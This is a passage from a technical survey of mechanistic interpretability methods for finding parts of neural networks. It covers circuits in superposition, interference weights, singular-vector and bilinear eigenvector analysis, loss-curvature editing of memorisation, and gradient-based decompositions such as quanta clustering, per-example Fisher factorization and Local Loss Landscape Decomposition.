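If parts can outnumber neurons, something else must limit how many a network can hold. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) derives a limit by working out how to pack many small networks into a large one. It estimates that, ignoring logarithmic factors, T small networks with n weights each fit into a network with about k × T × n weights if no input uses more than k of the small networks. The limit grows with the number of weights, not the number of neurons. Bushnaq and Mendel conclude that there is no superposition in weight space, meaning that a network cannot hold more distinct operations than it has weights. Information theory supports this conclusion, because specifying each operation takes some minimum number of bits, which the weights have to store.

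The error analysis in that post was wrong for networks with several layers, because the noise compounded too quickly. The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025), fixes this with a different construction. It copies each neuron of a small circuit onto several neurons of the large network, and the next layer averages the copies. Circuits have to share neurons, but any two circuit neurons have at most one neuron of the large network in common. Signals from active circuits leak into idle ones through the shared neurons and return in the next layer as noise. The weights of idle circuits remain in the matrix, so this noise grows with the total number of circuits. ReLU units block most of it, as long as idle circuits can tolerate small disturbances.

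For a large network with D neurons per layer and circuits with d neurons per layer, of which at most z are in use at once, the corrected limit is roughly

T = D² / (z² d²)

This again leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With D = 1,000, d = 10 and z = 2, it allows 2,500 circuits, whereas giving each circuit its own neurons would allow 100. Doubling D would quadruple the first number but only double the second. The number of features a network can store without computing on them grows much faster, exponentially in D. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024) gives an earlier construction, which uses error-correcting layers so that a network of width D can emulate logical circuits of width about D^1.5.

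These formulas describe very wide networks, and the advantage may be hard to obtain at ordinary sizes. *Rotations in Superposition* (2025) tested the corrected framework in hand-coded networks that rotate two-dimensional inputs. According to the discussion under the post, the scheme works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, which leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop. If the same threshold applied to the example above, the network could hold only 40 circuits, fewer than with dedicated neurons. Superposition would fit more circuits than dedicated neurons only if the network were more than 250 times as wide as each circuit.

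The form of the construction matters as much to the search for parts as its capacity. Each weight matrix, at least after the first layer, is a sum with one term per circuit, so the network's weight vector is a sum of vectors that each implement one circuit. If trained networks shared this property, a suitable procedure might recover the circuits from the weights. *Circuits in Superposition 2* also suggests a limit to how far a circuit can spread. Every neuron that lets a circuit's signal through also lets noise through, so each circuit should use only a small fraction of the neurons. But the construction doesn't show that gradient descent would find such weights, and Bushnaq and Mendel say that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would favor such circuits.

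In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubt that circuits always add up in this way. Suppose a network has to double each of two features that never occur together, but has only one number to carry them. It can store one feature as positive values and the other as negative values, so that a single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature's circuit were a separate part with a weight of 2, the parts would sum to 4, twice the correct weight. In such cases, the shared weight is more like the maximum of the two circuits' weights than their sum.

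One could reply that the shared weight is a single part that does one job, doubling. Olah and colleagues concede this for the simple case, but find this view less natural when two features only partly share their weights and need different values. Braun and colleagues openly make the same additive assumption and say that whether it holds in realistic networks is an empirical question.

### Interference weights

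Even when the features are correct, the connections between them can be misleading. In the three-topic example, each topic connects to itself with strength 1 and to each of the others with strength −0.5. Anthropic's researchers call such end-to-end connections virtual weights. Of the nine virtual weights, the three that connect a topic to itself carry out the intended copying. The other six are interference weights, which exist only because three directions have to share two dimensions, and which do nothing useful or make the predictions worse.

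Olah and colleagues trained a toy network with 100 features and 20 dimensions twice, from different random starts. The useful virtual weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other.

Nicholas Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for the same thing in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They described the layer's neurons with a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but trained to imitate a layer's computation using a larger set of features. They then wrote out all of the roughly 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and predictions. They scored virtual weights on effectiveness and helpfulness. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a virtual weight would change the output probabilities,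 for better or worse. Helpfulness is how much the loss rises when the virtual weight is removed, so a harmful one has a negative score.

One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes correctly by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any prediction is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths through the network usually outweigh it, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. Someone who inferred what the model knows from its largest virtual weights would therefore include a connection that only does harm. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest virtual weights promote Chinese characters and are among the most helpful.

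Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1, compared with a final training loss of about 3.3. However, 47.6% of the virtual weights in a random sample had a positive average effect on the model's predictions. Turner, Wu and Batson estimate that preserving 99% of the total helpfulness would require 13.6% of the virtual weights, or about 45 million, which is about fifteen times the number of weights in the original model.

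If a network cannot hold more distinct operations than it has weights, most of those 45 million connections cannot be separate mechanisms. They would have to come from a smaller number of operations, each involving many tokens and features. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that better scoring of individual connections would not make the model much sparser, but that different units of description might. For example, the model may sort tokens by language or part of speech and compute with those groups, so that one simple rule shows up as thousands of connections between individual tokens.

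Their scores could help identify better units, because with the right units nearly all connections should be ineffective or harmful. Splitting the weights into parameter components would not by itself remove interference. Components in different layers still pass information through the same narrow residual stream, so Turner, Wu and Batson expect the connections between components to contain similar interference.

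## Directions computed from the weight matrices and the loss curvature

Faithfulness, minimality and simplicity are criteria for a good set of parts, but they don't provide a way to find one. The method that takes the least compute is to calculate candidate directions with a fixed formula from the weights, the activations or the curvature of the loss, which are all easy to collect. Researchers have tried several such formulas, and each works on some networks but fails in a different way.

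### Singular vectors read as lists of words

Singular value decomposition applies to a weight matrix M as readily as to a change in the weights. It gives

M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where the singular value σᵢ is the size of the component that reads vᵢ and writes uᵢ.

In 2022, two researchers applied singular value decomposition to weight matrices in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They chose matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, so that one singular vector in each pair had as many entries as the stream. GPT-2 makes predictions by multiplying the stream by an unembedding matrix, which gives every token a score. The researchers multiplied the singular vectors by the same matrix and listed the highest-scoring tokens. Many lists had an obvious theme. In one late attention head, separate vectors gave words for recordings, newspapers and social media. Random matrices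 gave no such themes.

They then judged 960 vectors by hand, 40 from each of the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium. In the later layers, about 70–80% of the leading vectors had a clear theme, but few did in the earliest layers. The first vector of a matrix usually corresponded only to very common or very rare words. The method also failed on the query and key matrices, perhaps because these often match tokens by position or grammar instead of meaning.

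A readable list is weak evidence that the network uses the direction as a unit. Singular value decomposition also finds themes in a table of which words occur in which documents, and that table contains no algorithm. Removing a term from the matrix is a better test. When the researchers removed a term associated with fire, the word "fire" became less likely in a sentence that called for it, and the drop was larger than for other terms. Removing a term associated with ice made "fire" more likely. But a single removal rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, because many layers had similar effects.

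A more serious problem is that singular vectors must be perpendicular. This is why the decomposition returned the neurons instead of the two mechanisms in the earlier example, and it also limits the number of directions. The matrix that writes French, cooking and code into two dimensions does so along three directions, but singular value decomposition can return only two. Its two singular values are both 1.22, and when singular values tie, any perpendicular pair of directions is equally valid. One such pair has French as its first direction and a contrast between cooking and code as its second. When singular values nearly tie, a small change to the matrix can rotate the singular vectors substantially. The singular vectors of [[3.01, 0], [0, 2.99]] lie along the coordinate axes, while those of [[3, 0.01], [0.01, 3]] lie at 45 degrees to the axes, although no entry differs by more than 0.01.

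The order of the terms is also an unreliable guide to their importance. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of three pretrained transformers, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B, with the known distribution for random matrices. Values that fit the distribution suggest that training left that part of the matrix close to its random start. The NeurIPS 2025 version reports clear departures from the distribution among both the smallest and the largest singular values. The singular vectors for both groups overlap with the main directions of the activations, so the paper treats both as learned structure. Training may produce a small singular value so that a layer ignores a common direction in its input.

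*SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* (ICML 2026) still defends the approach, proposing it as a training-free replacement for sparse autoencoders. It reports that the matrices in a transformer's neuron layers split into perpendicular, interpretable rank-one parts. The decomposition produces perpendicular parts from any matrix, so only their interpretability is a finding about those models.

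### Eigenvectors of layers without a nonlinearity

Singular vectors describe one matrix at a time, but a layer of neurons uses two matrices with a nonlinearity between them. A ReLU neuron is active on only some inputs, so no single matrix can replace the two for all inputs.

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, get around this by changing the network. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of a transformer layer that consists of neurons.) In many current models, each neuron computes two weighted sums, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the two results. A bilinear layer leaves out the curve. If the neuron's two lists of weights are w and v, its output is

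(w·x)(v·x) = sum of wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ over all pairs of inputs i and j

The weights now form a table, w vᵀ, of how strongly each pair of inputs interacts. To study an output direction, one adds up the neurons' tables in the proportions in which that direction combines the neurons. The entries for (i, j) and (j, i) multiply the same product, so one can replace both with their average. The result is a symmetric matrix Q, whose eigenvectors q₁, q₂, … are perpendicular directions that Q only stretches, by factors called eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂, and so on. The output is then exactly

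λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + …

A neuron with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) multiplies its two inputs. Its Q is [[0, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], with eigenvalue 0.5 along (1, 1) and −0.5 along (1, −1). With the eigenvectors scaled to length one, the output is 0.25(x₁ + x₂)² − 0.25(x₁ − x₂)². The input (1, 0) gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and (1, 1) gives 1 − 0 = 1. The neuron acts as an AND gate, which appears in the weights as one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size.

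Pearce and colleagues found almost this pattern in a six-layer language model trained on children's stories. One output feature responds when a negation such as "not" accompanies a feature that makes negative words likely. The output feature then makes positive words likely instead. Its two outlying eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature on its own activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their effects cancel. Adding a negation strengthens the activation of the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. They chose this example because it was clear. In a broader test on three language models, they predicted the activations of sparse autoencoder features from the top eigenvectors alone. The correlation averaged about 0.65 with one eigenvector on inputs where the feature was active, and exceeded 0.75 for most features with two.

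The results on images are clearer. In networks that classify handwritten digits, the leading eigenvectors look like the strokes of each digit, and keeping only a few per digit lowers accuracy by about 0.01%. Networks trained from different random starts have similar leading eigenvectors, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9 (1 would mean identical directions). Pearce and colleagues also trained a bilinear network on a task from a public interpretability challenge. The network had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its photographic negative. A single large positive eigenvector computed that resemblance, and they could identify it from the weights without the training data.

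Bilinear networks perform only slightly worse than networks with the usual smooth activation function. In a test on networks with about 30 million weights, the one with the smooth function reached the bilinear network's final loss with 6% fewer passes through the data, but after equal training time their losses were 1.336 and 1.337, respectively. An existing model can also be made bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually removed the activation function from TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, during further training on 400 million tokens. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that had the same extra training but kept the function.

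The analysis also needs an output direction to start from. The digit classifier has one per digit, but the directions inside a deep language model came from sparse autoencoders, which brings back the dependence on data that the method was meant to avoid. The results also depend on how long the autoencoder is trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, its reconstruction error hardly improved, but the average correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

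Tracing a computation through several layers also multiplies the number of directions. Each eigenvector in a later layer becomes an output direction for the layer before it and has its own full set of eigenvectors there, so ten per step become a hundred after two layers and a thousand after three. The eigenvectors for a given output are perpendicular, like singular vectors, so they will not match the directions in a layer that uses overlapping ones. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on the same method, adds that the resulting features need not be sparse. Many may be active on the same input, which makes a description worse by the minimality criterion.

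### Directions along which the loss hardly changes

Another approach is to discard what the network doesn't use before looking for structure in the rest. A degenerate direction in weight space is one along which the loss hardly changes. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, and the correct output is the input itself. The loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero at a = b = 1. Adding 0.1 to both weights, a step along (1, 1), gives 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 and a loss of 0.0441. Adding 0.1 to a and subtracting 0.1 from b, a step along (1, −1), gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 and a loss of only 0.0001, so (1, −1) is degenerate at this point. This happens because the loss depends only on the product of a and b, which is the rescaling symmetry described earlier.

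Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures how much degeneracy there is. It asks how fast the volume of weight settings with a loss below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero. Leaving out logarithmic factors,

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

where λ is the learning coefficient (not an eigenvalue). If the loss rises like a bowl in two weights, the low-loss region is a disc whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. For (ab − 1)², with the weights confined to a limited range, the region is a thin strip along the curve ab = 1. Its width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. Making ε a hundred times smaller shrinks the disc a hundredfold but the strip only tenfold. A lower λ means that the loss constrains the weights less.

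*Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) draws on this theory to suggest that trained networks that generalise well have more degeneracy than their known symmetries account for. If so, their weights and activations would contain much detail that is irrelevant to the algorithm and hides the features that matter to it. The paper cautions that these predictions apply directly only at the lowest possible loss, which real networks don't reach. The learning coefficient is also a single number for a whole solution, so it can show that superfluous directions exist but can't identify the useful ones.

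### The Local Interaction Basis

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, turned this idea into a procedure. They work with directions in activation space but choose them by their effect on later layers. The procedure starts at the last layer and works backwards, with two steps at each layer:

1. Subtract the average activation, rotate to the axes along which the activations vary most (their principal components), drop axes with almost no variation and rescale the others to equal variance.
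2. Collect the Jacobians for all inputs. A Jacobian is a table of how much each feature in the next layer changes when an activation in this layer changes slightly. Stack these tables, compute the singular value decomposition of the stack, rotate to the directions that it reads, drop those with singular values near zero and scale the rest by their influence.

As a formula, a layer's activations f become the features

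f̂ = Λ^½ V (D^½)⁺ U H f

where, from right to left, H subtracts the average, U rotates to the principal components, D holds their variances, V rotates to the directions from the stacked Jacobians and Λ holds their importance. The plus sign denotes an inverse that leaves zeros at zero, and so drops the empty axes.

Suppose a layer has two activations that vary a hundred times as much along (1, −1) as along (1, 1), and the next layer only adds them. Principal component analysis, which stops after the rotation in step 1, ranks (1, −1) first. Moving along (1, −1) doesn't change the sum, so that direction has a singular value of zero in step 2 and the procedure drops it. The second rotation should also align features across layers so that each one affects few others.

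Bushnaq and colleagues compared their new basis with a baseline from principal component analysis. They first tested a small transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 113, because researchers already knew the algorithm learned for this task. Across five training runs, the middle layer had about 14 irrelevant features in the baseline and 3 in the new basis. However, the new features did not match single parts of the known algorithm any more reliably than the baseline features did.

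The second test was a simple image classifier with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. Keeping 25 connections between each pair of layers was enough to stay within 0.1 percentage points of the original accuracy. One direction in each layer separated animals from vehicles almost entirely by itself, whereas the baseline spread this distinction over several directions. When Bushnaq and colleagues set the direction to its average value for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%, which is good evidence that they had interpreted it correctly.

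On language models, the advantage mostly disappeared. In GPT-2 small, the first four directions tracked a token's position in the text, but the baseline found those too. Most of the others had no clear meaning. One responded most strongly to the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this did not explain its moderate responses to other inputs. In either basis, removing 80–95% of the connections raised the loss by up to 0.1, which Bushnaq and colleagues consider a fairly large rise. The remaining connections were still too dense to interpret, and the researchers found no separate modules.

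They suspect that it was wrong to assume that a language model's layer has no more features than dimensions. This explanation fits the theory of superposition, but the experiment did not test it separately. The criteria of Braun and colleagues drop the assumption. They also involve a different kind of degeneracy, because parameter components are superfluous only on some inputs, while the learning coefficient concerns directions that are superfluous over the whole dataset.

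### Ranking directions by curvature

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends along a direction, and degenerate directions have very little of it. A direction that matters for only a few inputs should look nearly degenerate in the loss averaged over a large dataset. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) uses this to separate memorised text from more general abilities. Measuring the curvature for every pair of weights is impractical, since a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix has 256 trillion ordered pairs.

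An approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) needs only two much smaller matrices:

A = average of a aᵀ, where a is the input to the weight matrix

G = average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient at its output

Along a rank-one weight direction u vᵀ, the slope of the loss on one example is (u·g)(v·a), where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The average of the squared slope measures curvature if the labels used to compute the gradients are sampled from the model's predictions. K-FAC estimates this average by treating the two factors as independent and multiplying the averages of their squares. Let G be the average of g gᵀ and A the average of a aᵀ. If u is a unit eigenvector of G with eigenvalue λ, and v is a unit eigenvector of A with eigenvalue μ, the estimated curvature along u vᵀ is λμ.

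For example, if G has eigenvalues 4 and 1, and A has eigenvalues 9 and 1, the four directions have curvatures of 36, 9, 4 and 1, which total 50. Merullo and colleagues rewrite the weight matrix in these directions. Starting from the highest curvature, they keep directions until the curvatures add up to a chosen share of the total, and set the rest to zero. If the share were 60%, they would keep only the first direction.

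Removing flat directions can suppress memorisation, even though earlier studies linked memorised examples to sharp curvature, because the curvature is averaged over many examples. Suppose each of a thousand memorised passages depends on its own direction, which has a curvature of 100 on that passage and zero on the others. Averaged over all the passages, each of these directions has a curvature of only 0.1, while a shared direction with a curvature of 1 on every passage still has an average of 1.

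Merullo and colleagues edited three late layers of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion weights. In each layer, they kept 60% of the curvature in two of the three MLP matrices. They measured recitation on passages and quotations that the original model completed word for word.

| Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting passages from the training data | 99.9 | 3.4 |
| Reciting historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 |
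| Mathematical word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 |
| Trivia with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 |
| Science questions with the relevant fact supplied | 88.8 | 89.4 |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 |

In math problems, the edit often damaged only the calculation. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same reasoning as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edited model mostly retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, but its accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%.

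The gains in logic deserve more caution, because in Merullo and colleagues' example of improved reasoning, the edited model still evaluates "False or not (True)" as true. It reaches the correct final answer only because it then combines the terms differently.

The drop in arithmetic performance may occur because the model memorised sums, or because it calculates them with precise machinery that few other tasks use. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open, and a curvature score cannot distinguish them.

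It is also unclear whether reducing recitation in language models requires the curvature directions in particular. Removing small singular values instead, after a search for the best layer and settings, cut recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations. This raised the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss per token) from 19.0 to 22.5, while the curvature edit raised it to 22.8. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a smaller language model, where it left 27.7% of quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for the singular-value edit. It also did better in an image classifier that had learned random labels for 10% of its training images. Both edits reduced the classifier's predictions of the memorised labels from 81.6% to 3.5%, but the curvature edit recovered the true label for 66.5% of those images, compared with 58.9% for the singular-value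 edit.

Comparison with Balanced Subnet, a supervised method, shows how much the curvature edit removes besides recitation. Balanced Subnet switches off individual weights after training on examples of text to forget. Afterwards, the model still recited 60% of the quotations, none of which were among the training examples, but it also still scored 61.0% on the mathematical word problems. Computing the curvature edit's directions requires no such examples, although Merullo and colleagues did use memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

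The ranking has two further weaknesses as a way to find parts. Like an ordering by size, it depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones halves the gradient at that neuron, which alters G and can change both the directions and their order. The ranking also groups directions by how much of the data uses them, not by what they do. A direction used for only one poem can be grouped with a direction used for only one multiplication because both have the same low average curvature.

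## Directions found by comparing the gradients of individual examples

Researchers can compare the gradients of individual examples instead of averaging curvature over a whole dataset. They can compute these gradients after training, without updating the weights. If two examples' gradients point in the same direction, the network may be using the same mechanism for both. These gradients are all computed at the final weights, whereas each entry in a training record reflects the weights at that step.

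For a single layer, the similarity of two gradients has a simple form. If one example has input x and output error e, and another has input x′ and output error e′, then

dot product of the gradients = (e · e′) × (x · x′)

The gradients of two examples line up only if both their inputs and their errors do. If the inputs are the same but the errors are opposite, the gradients point in opposite directions, even though the same weights produced both outputs.

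### One skill per prediction

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that networks learn indivisible modules called quanta. A quantum might retrieve a fact or carry out a simple algorithm, and a network has either learned it or not. The researchers wanted to explain why a model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, even though particular abilities can appear suddenly. If larger models learn more quanta, starting with the most useful, the many small drops in loss average out to a smooth curve.

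To look for quanta, they used the smallest model in the Pythia family, which has 19 million weights, not counting those that convert tokens to vectors and back. They took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a probability above 90% (a loss below 0.1). They scaled each token's gradient to length one, so that only its direction mattered, and measured the angle between every pair of gradients. A standard clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into 400 groups based on these angles.

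Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually made for a consistent reason. A more abstract cluster contained predictions that continued numerical sequences, where the correct number varied. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained predictions of commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

Michaud and colleagues also predicted from their theory that cluster sizes, ranked from largest to smallest, would fall as a power law with exponent −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. On an artificial task with a known exponent of −1.4, the same procedure gave about −1.1, so the cluster sizes are weak evidence for or against the theory.

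Clustering puts each prediction in exactly one group, which is right only if the network uses one quantum for it. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic, because the loss on most tokens improves at several model sizes, as if several quanta contributed. They also left out predictions that copy a sequence from earlier in the text, partly because early trials had trouble grouping them. This gap is worrying because induction heads, which do this copying, are among the best-known mechanisms in language models. Given the formula above, one possible reason for the trouble is that copying "Curie" and copying "Paris" may use the same heads, but the errors at the output concern different tokens.

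### Several factors per prediction

The gradient of the loss covers only the token that actually came next. Matena and Raffel (2023), in *Uncovering Language Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization*, replaced it with a matrix that covers every possible answer y:

F = sum over answers of p(y) × g gᵀ

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y, and g is the gradient of log p(y). For a small change δ in the weights, the KL-divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀFδ. Suppose a network with two weights gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, with gradients (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The gradients average to zero, but F is [[4, 0], [0, 0]]. Changing the first weight by 0.1 produces a KL-divergence of about 0.02, while changing the second has no effect in this approximation.

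Matena and Raffel then look for a shared set of directions h such that each example's F is approximately a sum of matrices h hᵀ with nonnegative coefficients. Several directions can contribute to one example's F. Reversing h leaves h hᵀ unchanged, so examples that depend on the same weights can now share a direction even when their errors are opposite.

In a later revision of their paper, Matena and Raffel applied the method to SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. Human raters saw at least a possible common theme in 78% of the directions for a topic-labelling task and 90% for trivia questions, compared with 3% and 1% of random groups of examples. Matena and Raffel also looked for directions whose 16 strongest examples all had the same correct label but not the same prediction from the model. On three classification tasks, between 1.9% and 20.5% of the directions met this criterion,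 but none of the gradient clusters did. Such a direction probably reflects a factor that favours the right answer but is sometimes outweighed.

Matena and Raffel tested causation by moving the weights along a direction. Depending on the task, the predictions for that direction's strongest examples changed 12.5 to 45 times as much as those for random examples, measured by KL-divergence. For gradient clusters, the ratio was 3.8 to 33. They had stored the directions in compressed form, and recovered them using the questionable assumption that each involves relatively few individual weights. The way gradient descent spreads its updates gives little reason to expect this, but the selective effects show that the recovered directions carry real information.

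### Local Loss Landscape Decomposition

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, look for directions that can rebuild each example's gradient from a few pieces. Their procedure resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it rewrites gradients instead of activations:

1. Run the network on an example and on a second, randomly chosen example, whose output serves as the reference.
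2. Measure the divergence between the two outputs and compute its gradient with respect to the weights, holding the reference fixed.
3. Multiply the gradient by an encoder matrix, which gives one score for each candidate direction.
4. Keep the largest 10% of the scores across a batch of examples, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.
5. Multiply the remaining scores by a decoder matrix, whose columns are the candidate directions, to reconstruct the gradient.

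Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, which is the length of the difference between the original and reconstructed gradients, divided by the length of the original. A reference output is necessary because an output's divergence from itself is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. Chrisman and colleagues considered using the average output as the reference instead, but an average may not resemble any output the network produces.

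A full direction has as many entries as the network has weights, so the method stores each direction in a low-rank form called a Tucker decomposition. For a weight matrix, this consists of a small core matrix and two thin matrices, one for its rows and one for its columns. With a 25 by 25 core, a direction in a 250 by 250 weight matrix takes 625 + 2 × 6,250 = 13,125 numbers instead of 62,500.

They first tried the method on small networks whose mechanisms they could predict:

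- **Five features stored in two dimensions.** Each of five rank-one directions matched the path of one feature. The reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference when several features are active.
- **Ten inputs mixed into ten outputs through five neurons.** The mechanisms share weights here, but each direction still followed one input, with an error of 6.4%. The mixing coefficients that they read off the directions correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).
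- **Thirty inputs in six groups that switch on and off together.** Given eight directions, the method matched six to the groups and left two unused. Rank-one directions rebuilt the gradients nearly as well as rank-five ones, although each mechanism should have rank five, so the error is a poor guide to a mechanism's rank.
- **Five inputs squared by a network with four hidden layers.** Each direction followed one input, but the error was 32%. Chrisman and colleagues blame much of this on the 10% setting, which allowed an average of only half a direction per example.

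In the five-feature network, moving the weights along one direction mainly changed the output for the corresponding feature, and a large enough step switched that computation off. In the squaring network, the effects were also mostly limited to the matching input, although large steps began to disturb the others.

The results on real models are more tentative. Chrisman and colleagues split a middle attention block of a language model with 8 million weights into 100 directions, with a reconstruction error of 40%. For one direction, the strongest examples all ended in "Thank", and the most affected prediction was "you". Another direction covered both "shook his", which the model continues with "head", and "look at each", which it continues with "other". This direction could represent either one mechanism for set phrases or two mechanisms that the method failed to separate.

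Chrisman and colleagues also decomposed a middle block of MobileNetV3, a convolutional network that classifies images by sliding small filters across them. The error was lower, at 23%, and some directions responded to animal faces or particular backgrounds. But many directions were harder to interpret than those in the language model, and 40% were never active. They call their findings on both models mainly qualitative, and they ran interventions only on the toy networks.

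### Rebuilding gradients instead of weights

These directions meet something like the criteria of minimality and simplicity, because each example uses only a few directions and each direction has low rank. But the directions don't have to add up to the network's weights.

The earlier matrix W, which combines two mechanisms, shows that an example's gradient can differ from the mechanism the example uses. Mechanism 1 reads (1, 0) and writes (0.707, 0.707), and the input (0.8, −0.6) uses only that mechanism. Suppose the output error on this input lies along the direction that mechanism 1 writes. The gradient then reads the input's direction, (0.8, −0.6), rather than (1, 0). The input (0, 1) doesn't use mechanism 1, so a step of length one along the mechanism leaves its output unchanged, but the same step along the gradient changes that output by (−0.42, −0.42).

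If we find mechanism 2's gradient direction the same way, no multiples of the two directions add up to W. This problem disappears when inputs that need different mechanisms are perpendicular. In Chrisman and colleagues' toy networks, each feature has its own input, so the problem could not show up in the first layer.

### The cost of gradients and the limits of data

One objection in the sceptical argument is that this kind of method uses gradients that are each as large as the network itself. The gradients for Michaud and colleagues' 10,000 tokens contain 190 billion numbers in total. But they needed only the angle between each pair of gradients, and computing these similarities took a few hours on one graphics processor. Matena and Raffel used random projections, which approximately preserve dot products, to compress each gradient of SmolLM2 from about 360 million numbers to 16,192 or fewer.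 Reducing this to 1,024 numbers hardly affected their results on one task.

The low-rank form in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition helps only partly, because it makes the directions smaller but doesn't reduce the work of computing a gradient for every example. Chrisman and colleagues restricted themselves to single blocks to save memory and time, so their results on real models can't show a mechanism that spans several blocks. The largest model in these three papers' gradient comparisons has 1.7 billion weights.

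Sceptics also object that data contain only fragments of their real causes. Low-rank directions don't answer this objection, because compressing a gradient adds no information about the world. The clusters support it, since continuing a numbered list and placing a comma after a phrase about time are patterns in text rather than its causes. But a description of a language model's algorithm should include such patterns.

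That description can still have gaps, because a mechanism the model doesn't use on any of the chosen examples may not show up in their gradients. Michaud and colleagues, for instance, excluded all examples on which their model was uncertain.

### When the slope misjudges a removal

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the trained weights. Removing a mechanism can move the weights a long way, and the slope may change along the way. Suppose a mechanism adds 10 to a model's score for "yes" and nothing else distinguishes "yes" from "no". The probability of "yes" is then 99.995%, and removing the mechanism lowers it to 50%. Extending the initial slope over the full 10 points predicts a drop of less than 0.05 percentage points, because the probability barely changes with the score at that point.

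A gradient can also miss a mechanism that keeps a neuron switched off. If a ReLU neuron receives 3 from one mechanism and −5 from another, the sum is −2 and the neuron outputs zero. Small changes to either mechanism don't affect the output, so both have a gradient of zero, even though removing the second would raise the output to 3.

Gradients can also overestimate the effect of removing a mechanism that spans several layers. If three layers each multiply a signal by a weight of 1, the output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, and its slope with respect to each weight is 1. Adding up the slopes predicts that setting all three weights to zero will lower the output by 3, but it falls by only 1.

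Chrisman and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on local gradients being a good guide to larger changes. They suspect this works because large models have more weights than they need, and they hope random references will average out some of the error. Changing the reference changes the divergence they measure, but not the point in weight space where they measure its slope.

### Sampling the neighbourhood of the trained weights

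Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, sample many weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss. Their measure, called a susceptibility, describes how a chosen part of the network would respond to a small shift in the data, such as a little more computer code. They show that they can calculate it without changing the data. For an attention head and a single token,

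susceptibility = −covariance(rise in overall loss from changing the head's weights, loss on the token − overall loss)

Each value is measured relative to the head's average over tokens. If the value is negative, changes to the head that raise the overall loss also tend to make this token less likely, so the head supports the prediction. A positive value means the head opposes it.

They applied this to a language model with 3 million weights and 16 attention heads, and looked for the main patterns in the table of tokens and heads. The first pattern distinguished the starts of words from their ends and accounted for over 95% of the variation in each layer. The second gave positive values to the five heads that earlier work had identified as the induction circuit, and negative values to the other eleven. The same division appeared in models trained from four random starts.

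This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a list of similar examples, but the second pattern accounted for only 1.83% of the variation in the first layer and 0.39% in the second layer. The method also starts from the model's built-in attention heads, so it can group heads but can't find a mechanism spread across parts of them. The susceptibilities correlated very little with the effects of ablation. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the susceptibilities provide new information, but it also means that they can't replace ablation.

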